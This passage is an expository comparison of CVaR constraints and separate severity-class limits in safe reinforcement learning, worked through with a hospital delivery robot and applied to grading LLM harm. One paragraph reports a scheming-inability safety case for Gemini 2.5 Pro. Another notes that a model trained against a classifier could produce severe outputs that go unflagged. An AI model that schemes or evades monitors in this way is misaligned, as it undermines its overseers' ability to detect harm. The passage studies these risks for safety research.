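People can rate the severity of a harm with a number or by putting it in a class, such as minor or severe. CVaR needs numbers, because it averages them. With classes, a designer can limit each one on its own:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C_k]\le d_k\quad\text{for every class } k=1,\dots,K.$$

Here $C_k$ counts only the harm of class $k$ in an episode, and $d_k$ is the budget for that class. For the hospital robot, $C_1$ is the number of wall brushes in a delivery, and $C_2$ is 1 if the robot hits a person and 0 otherwise, so $\mathbb{E}[C_2]$ is the probability of hitting someone. Both limits still apply to expectations, but wall brushes don't count toward the second one.

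Suppose the hospital allows an average of 0.5 wall brushes per delivery and a probability of 0.00001 of hitting a person.

| Policy | Wall brushes per delivery (limit 0.5) | Probability of hitting a person (limit 0.00001) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.0001 | Fails |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | Passes |

A exceeds the collision limit by a factor of ten, and would still fail if it never brushed a wall.

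B passes so easily only because its probabilities are known. In practice, the hospital would need about 300,000 deliveries without a collision to verify that B meets the limit. Rejecting a policy as bad as A would take fewer deliveries. Two or more collisions in 35,500 deliveries would happen only 5% of the time if the collision rate were exactly at the limit, but 87% of the time under A.

### Exchange rates and tail fractions

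A CVaR budget lets the robot make up for more collisions by brushing fewer walls. Separate limits do not allow this exchange.

Training still penalizes each harm, because every class has its own multiplier, but the ratio between the penalties can now change. Suppose the multiplier is 2 for brushes and 2,000 for collisions. If the robot keeps hitting too many people, training can raise the collision multiplier to 20,000 without changing the one for brushes. With a single constraint on the weighted total, one multiplier scales both penalties, so their ratio stays at 1,000 to 1.

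With separate limits, the designer also doesn't have to choose a tail fraction. The designer has to justify the budgets instead, which is probably easier because a hospital can compare one collision in 100,000 deliveries with the record of its human porters, but has no such benchmark for a CVaR of 2 at $\alpha=0.1$.

Separate limits are also easier to audit. An inspector can check a collision limit with a log of collisions and the number of deliveries. Checking a CVaR limit also requires a cost for every incident, and if the designer later revises the cost of a broken hip, all the past CVaR figures change. The audit of software agents by Liu and colleagues already sorts violations by severity, so it could report a separate rate for each level without more data.

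### Harm that comes in degrees

Separate limits work less well when minor and severe harm differ only in degree. Suppose the hospital counts contact with a person as severe at 0.5 metres per second or faster, and counts slower contact as minor, like brushing a wall. A robot that bumps into a patient at 0.49 metres per second in every third delivery meets both limits, so they give it no incentive to slow down to 0.1. But a single contact at 0.5 uses up the allowance for 100,000 deliveries. Training would therefore tend to produce robots that keep their contacts just below 0.5 metres per second.

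Above the boundary, a collision at 0.6 metres per second counts the same as one at 3. If the robot can no longer avoid hitting someone, the severe limit gives it no reason to brake. A cost that rises smoothly with speed avoids both problems, and a CVaR constraint on that cost rewards braking as long as such collisions are in the tail.

The argument for CVaR is also strongest in the one-cost case. Kim and Oh motivate their method with two policies that have the same expected total cost, although one is riskier. A tail measure can distinguish them without a threshold for severe harm. The size of an excess can matter too, and a limit on how often episodes exceed the budget ignores it. The robot that Tetteh and Fleming trained with two hazards had a CVaR of 116.2, although only six of its 100 episodes were over budget. If those six had each cost 26, the same number would have been over budget,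 but CVaR would have been at most 25.6.

Many minor harms in one episode cause a similar problem. Suppose a policy W never hits anyone and brushes a wall once in 30% of deliveries. In one delivery out of 10,000, however, it gets wedged and brushes the wall 1,000 times. W averages 0.4 brushes per delivery, so it passes both of the hospital's limits. Its CVaR at $\alpha=0.01$ is 10.99, compared with 2 for B, so a CVaR budget of 10 would reject it. The designer could instead define a delivery with more than 50 brushes as a separate class of harm, but would have to anticipate that such deliveries could happen.

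Neither approach counts a harm that nobody has scored, such as a blocked fire door, though a learned cost model might give a high score to a harm its developers never listed. Severity classes can cover unexpected harms if they describe consequences instead of causes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) applies the World Health Organization's classes of patient harm (none, mild, moderate, severe and death) to medical advice. Under these classes, a death caused by a blocked fire door would have a class even if nobody had foreseen it.

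Separate limits also average harms within each class. If broken wrists and deaths are both classed as severe, a death counts the same as a broken wrist. The hospital could give deaths their own limit, but to verify a limit of one death per 10 million deliveries, it would need 30 million deliveries without a death. At 200 deliveries a day, that would take about 411 years.

The limit also averages across locations. Suppose one ward receives a tenth of all deliveries and has all the collisions. The hospital as a whole could meet its limit of one in 100,000 even if the rate on that ward was one in 10,000, the same as under policy A.

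### Several limits at once

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) uses two separate limits to fine-tune models that answer questions about images. One caps the average probability of useful help with harmful requests, and the other caps the average probability of refusing harmless ones. Each limit has its own multiplier, which training adjusts after every step. The two limits do not separate minor from severe harm, but the same method would work with one limit for each severity class.

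The example also shows when limits can conflict. A model that refuses everything gives no harmful help but breaks the limit on refusals. Limits on minor and severe harm alone are easier to satisfy together, because a robot that stays in the loading bay meets them all. They can conflict once the hospital also requires a certain number of deliveries. The robot might be able to keep away from people only by driving so close to the walls that it averages 0.9 brushes per delivery. The hospital would then have to choose between allowing more brushes and accepting fewer deliveries. A single CVaR constraint makes that choice less visible, because the balance is set during training by the ratio in the cost function.

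Even if some policy meets every limit, training may have trouble reaching it. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) points out that methods that make small policy updates can start from a policy where no single update can satisfy all the constraints. Such methods could fix one constraint per update, but the paper notes that this can be inefficient.

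The collision multiplier also changes unevenly, as it would for any rare harm. In batches of 1,000 deliveries, one collision raises it as much as 99 collision-free batches lower it.

The case for separate limits is strongest when the severe outcome is easy to recognise, different in kind from minor harm, and unacceptable above a known frequency. A delivery robot hitting a person meets all three conditions, but severely harmful text is often hard to recognise.

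### Sorting harmful responses

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, labeled by three severity levels and 19 harm categories, such as insults, cybercrime and threats to public health. Minor harm is brief, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm can seriously hurt individuals and needs a professional or government response. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, often affects whole groups, and needs national or international resources. On this scale, a robot that breaks one patient's hip has caused moderate harm.

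They trained a classifier to recognise the severity levels. It missed 36% of the severe pairs (recall 0.64), and 29% of the pairs it labelled severe were not severe (precision 0.71). It labelled 2.65% of all non-severe pairs as severe.

These error rates are far too high to enforce a limit of 0.00001. If ten out of a million responses were severe, the classifier would flag about six of them, along with about 26,500 responses that were not severe. Its precision reached 0.71 in testing only because roughly 9% of the test pairs were severe, a share calculated from the three rates. Ordinary conversations may produce fewer false alarms, since the test data contained many milder harms that are easy to confuse with severe ones. But the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of several thousand before most of the flagged responses were severe.

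Even if people checked every flag, they would miss the four severe responses that the classifier didn't flag. If the developer trained the model against the classifier, a growing share of the model's severe responses might go unflagged. The measured rate could then fall to zero while severe harm continued.

When Ji and colleagues fine-tuned language models, they followed Safe RLHF and used a single cost model rather than a separate limit for each severity level.

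Newer classifiers do better. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) described four severity levels for each of 11 topics and trained an eight-billion-parameter model to recognise them. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, was 80.9 on the most severe level and 78.4 on average. GPT-4o, given five examples, scored 64.5 and 54.3. The F1 score for the severe level in Ji and colleagues' data was 67, but the two tests used different data and definitions. Yin and colleagues' test set contains 988 responses written by language models to cover all four levels, so it gives little indication of how many false alarms the model would raise if severe responses were rare.

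People also disagree about severity. In the same study, at least three annotators rated each of 200 responses, and their agreement was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier cannot match a single annotator's labels much more closely than this.

Moving the boundary causes further errors. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested safety classifiers with three definitions of unsafe content. The strictest counts any harm, while the loosest counts only the top two of five severity tiers, so it is closest to a limit on severe harm. Qwen3Guard's F1 score for user prompts was 19.2% lower under the loosest definition than under the strictest, even though they had adjusted its decision threshold for each. They propose a score from 0 to 100 so that a developer can move the boundary without retraining, and report that it is more robust to such changes. To label their test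 data, they had people correct a language model's labels, which agreed with the human ones for only 63.2% of responses.

A CVaR constraint also needs information about severity. Pandit and colleagues use a classifier's probability that a response is unsafe as the cost, but this probability may provide little of that information. Yin and colleagues found that it is only weakly related to severity. For two of the three classifiers they examined, the average probability was above 0.9 at every severity level.

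### How AI developers grade severity

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much safe help as possible instead of either complying or refusing. Unsafe responses are graded as negligible, low, moderate or high in harm, but only for evaluation. In training, each response gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and its reward is $h\cdot s$.

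This reward puts severity and helpfulness on one scale. A severe violation has $s=0$. If a minor one has $s=0.8$, a severe violation loses five times as much reward as a minor one, compared with an equally helpful safe response, so training on the average reward treats five minor violations as equal to one severe violation. The reward for a severe violation can't fall below zero, so a catastrophe is penalised no more than any other response with $s=0$.

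The four grades combine severity with likelihood. Yuan and colleagues describe high harm as either a severe worst case or a high likelihood of at least moderate harm, and negligible harm as either a mild worst case or an extremely low likelihood. A response with an extremely small chance of causing a catastrophe fits both descriptions. A developer would have to settle this ambiguity before setting a limit for the highest grade, since such cases are the main reason for separate severity limits.

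The grades are still informative. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking were moderate or high in harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, an older model trained to refuse. The two models differ in many other ways, but severity also fell when only the safety training changed. In that comparison, the new method produced slightly more unsafe responses to malicious requests about illegal activities, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe. A single rate of unsafe responses would count this as a small loss, but separate limits would show whether the model had exceeded its limit for minor harm while improving on severe harm.

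These percentages are shares of unsafe responses, but a severity limit needs a rate over all responses. If 10% of a model's responses were unsafe and 3.7% of those were high in harm, 0.37% of all its responses would be high in harm. A model could lower the share of its failures that are high in harm just by adding minor failures.

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, but its argument did not define severe harm. Elsewhere, the company described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide which incidents qualify. The reviewers replied that, until society agrees, the company has to state what scale of harm its argument covers. For their own review, they took severe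 harm to mean losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident.

DeepMind reasonably argues that a company should not decide alone how much harm the public must tolerate. But a limit on severe harm is meaningless without a threshold for what counts as severe, and a developer can publish a provisional threshold for others to dispute. The reviewers also object that DeepMind did not explain why its argument covered only severe harm. Under the reviewers' threshold, an incident that killed 50 people would not count as severe if the financial losses and other casualties were small, so it would need a separate limit.

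### Tolerable frequencies in engineering

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with systems such as emergency shutdowns and fire protection. In *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025), the problem is how reliable such systems need to be once an accident has begun, with a fire in a road tunnel as the example. The paper divides the possible consequences into classes by severity and gives each class a tolerable frequency. Writing $w_k$ for the estimated frequency of class $k$, $\bar w_k$ for the tolerable frequency and $c_k$ for the severity, it allows two tests:

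$$w_k\le\bar w_k\;\text{ for every } k,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_k w_k c_k\le\sum_k \bar w_k c_k.$$

The first test sets a separate limit for each severity, while the second pools all the harm into one figure. With the hospital's limits and a collision cost of 1,000, the pooled allowance is $0.5\times1+0.00001\times1000=0.51$. Policy A's pooled harm is only 0.4, so it passes the second test despite failing the first. Because it brushes walls less often than allowed, its collision rate could rise to 0.00021, 21 times the limit, and it would still pass the second test.

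Jahanian leaves the choice between the tests to the people assessing the risk, so the precedent shows that separate limits are an established method, but not that engineers have rejected pooling. He notes that with verbal classes such as "minor" and "major", nobody has to put a price on a life. This practical advantage applies only to the first test, because the second requires a weight for every class.

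Engineers can also estimate frequencies too low to observe directly by multiplying the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each layer of protection fails. Suppose the robot's policy steers towards a person without braking in one delivery out of 1,000, and a separate emergency brake fails in one out of 100 such cases. The robot then hits a person in one delivery out of 100,000. The hospital could check the two figures, at 95% confidence for each, with about 3,000 deliveries without a dangerous approach and 300 staged brake tests without a failure. Checking the collision rate directly would take about 300,000 deliveries without a collision.

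The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the event that started the accident. Jahanian warns that this assumption is often unrealistic in complex systems. If a dirty sensor both misled the policy and disabled the brake, the true collision rate could be close to one in 1,000. Still, this method is probably the most practical way to support a very low severe-harm limit. It requires the designer to add protection outside the learned policy, whichever constraint the policy was trained under.

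### Priorities and combined designs

A designer can also rank the harms by priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* explains that under a strict lexicographic order, even an infinitesimal gain in the first objective is worth more than a large gain in the second. If avoiding collisions came first, the robot would give up every delivery to reduce the probability of a collision from one in ten billion to one in eleven billion. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give algorithms that provably converge to lexicographically optimal policies, and also apply them to safety constraints.

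Priorities are more practical when they apply only until each limit is met. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) ranks policies first by how many limits they meet, in order of priority. If two policies meet the same number, the one with the lower value for the next unmet limit ranks higher. The main objective matters only when both policies meet every limit. Suppose the collision limit comes before the brush limit, and a cautious policy V hits a person once in 200,000 deliveries but averages 0.9 brushes per delivery. B ranks first because it meets both limits, V second because it meets only the collision limit, and A last. A weighted sum that counts one collision as 1,000 brushes would put A ahead of V, with a mean cost of 0.4 against 0.905.

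This method checks the limits from every possible starting state, which the paper describes as conservative. This could help the hospital, because if the starting state includes the ward, a robot can no longer meet the limit by concentrating its collisions on one ward. Priorities also determine what to do when no available policy meets every limit, because training can reduce collisions first and then brushes.

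*LexiSafe* (2026) tests an order of priorities on recorded data, with separate costs for crashes and speeding. It trains the policy first to avoid crashes, then to control speed and finally to earn reward. In the last phase, reward rose while both costs stayed within their limits. The paper compares this method with a standard algorithm that maximised one weighted sum. Raising the weight on crashes did not reliably reduce that algorithm's violations, and no weight tested made it as safe as LexiSafe. This supports treating the two costs separately, but the methods differ in more than the weighting, and neither used a tail measure.

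Tail constraints and separate limits can also work together. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows each cost to have its own risk measure, including CVaR. Adding CVaR to the collision signal would achieve nothing, because for a harm this rare CVaR is just the mean divided by $\alpha$. It is more useful for wall brushes, which can pile up in one delivery. The hospital could limit the mean number of brushes, the probability of hitting a person and the CVaR of brushes:

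| Policy | Mean brushes (limit 0.5) | Probability of hitting a person (limit 0.00001) | CVaR of brushes at $\alpha=0.01$ (limit 10) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 1 | Fails on collisions |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | Passes |
| W (sometimes wedged) | 0.4 | 0 | 10.99 | Fails on brushes in one delivery |

A single CVaR constraint on total cost would give A and W the same result, because their costs have the same distribution. The combined design rejects both, for different reasons, and doesn't require deciding how many brushes are as bad as one collision. But W gets wedged as rarely as A hits someone, so a short trial would probably miss both problems.

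The simplest combination keeps a budget for expected minor harm and a probability limit for severe harm, and omits the third limit. This is enough if repeated minor harm in one delivery is no worse than the same harm spread over many deliveries. Each further limit adds a multiplier and another budget to justify, so the hospital should add one only for a harm that the existing limits don't cover.

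No published experiment appears to compare a CVaR constraint with separate severity limits on the same system. He et al. built all their methods on the same learning algorithm and network architecture, which provides part of the control this comparison needs, but every constraint they tested used a single cost. GuardedMaze, the maze with a short path that is sometimes guarded, would be an easy first test. A limit of 1% on the probability of meeting the guard excludes the short path, as the CVaR budget does, and allows the long one. Researchers could test which constraint leads to the long path more reliably, and whether the result changes as the guard becomes rarer.
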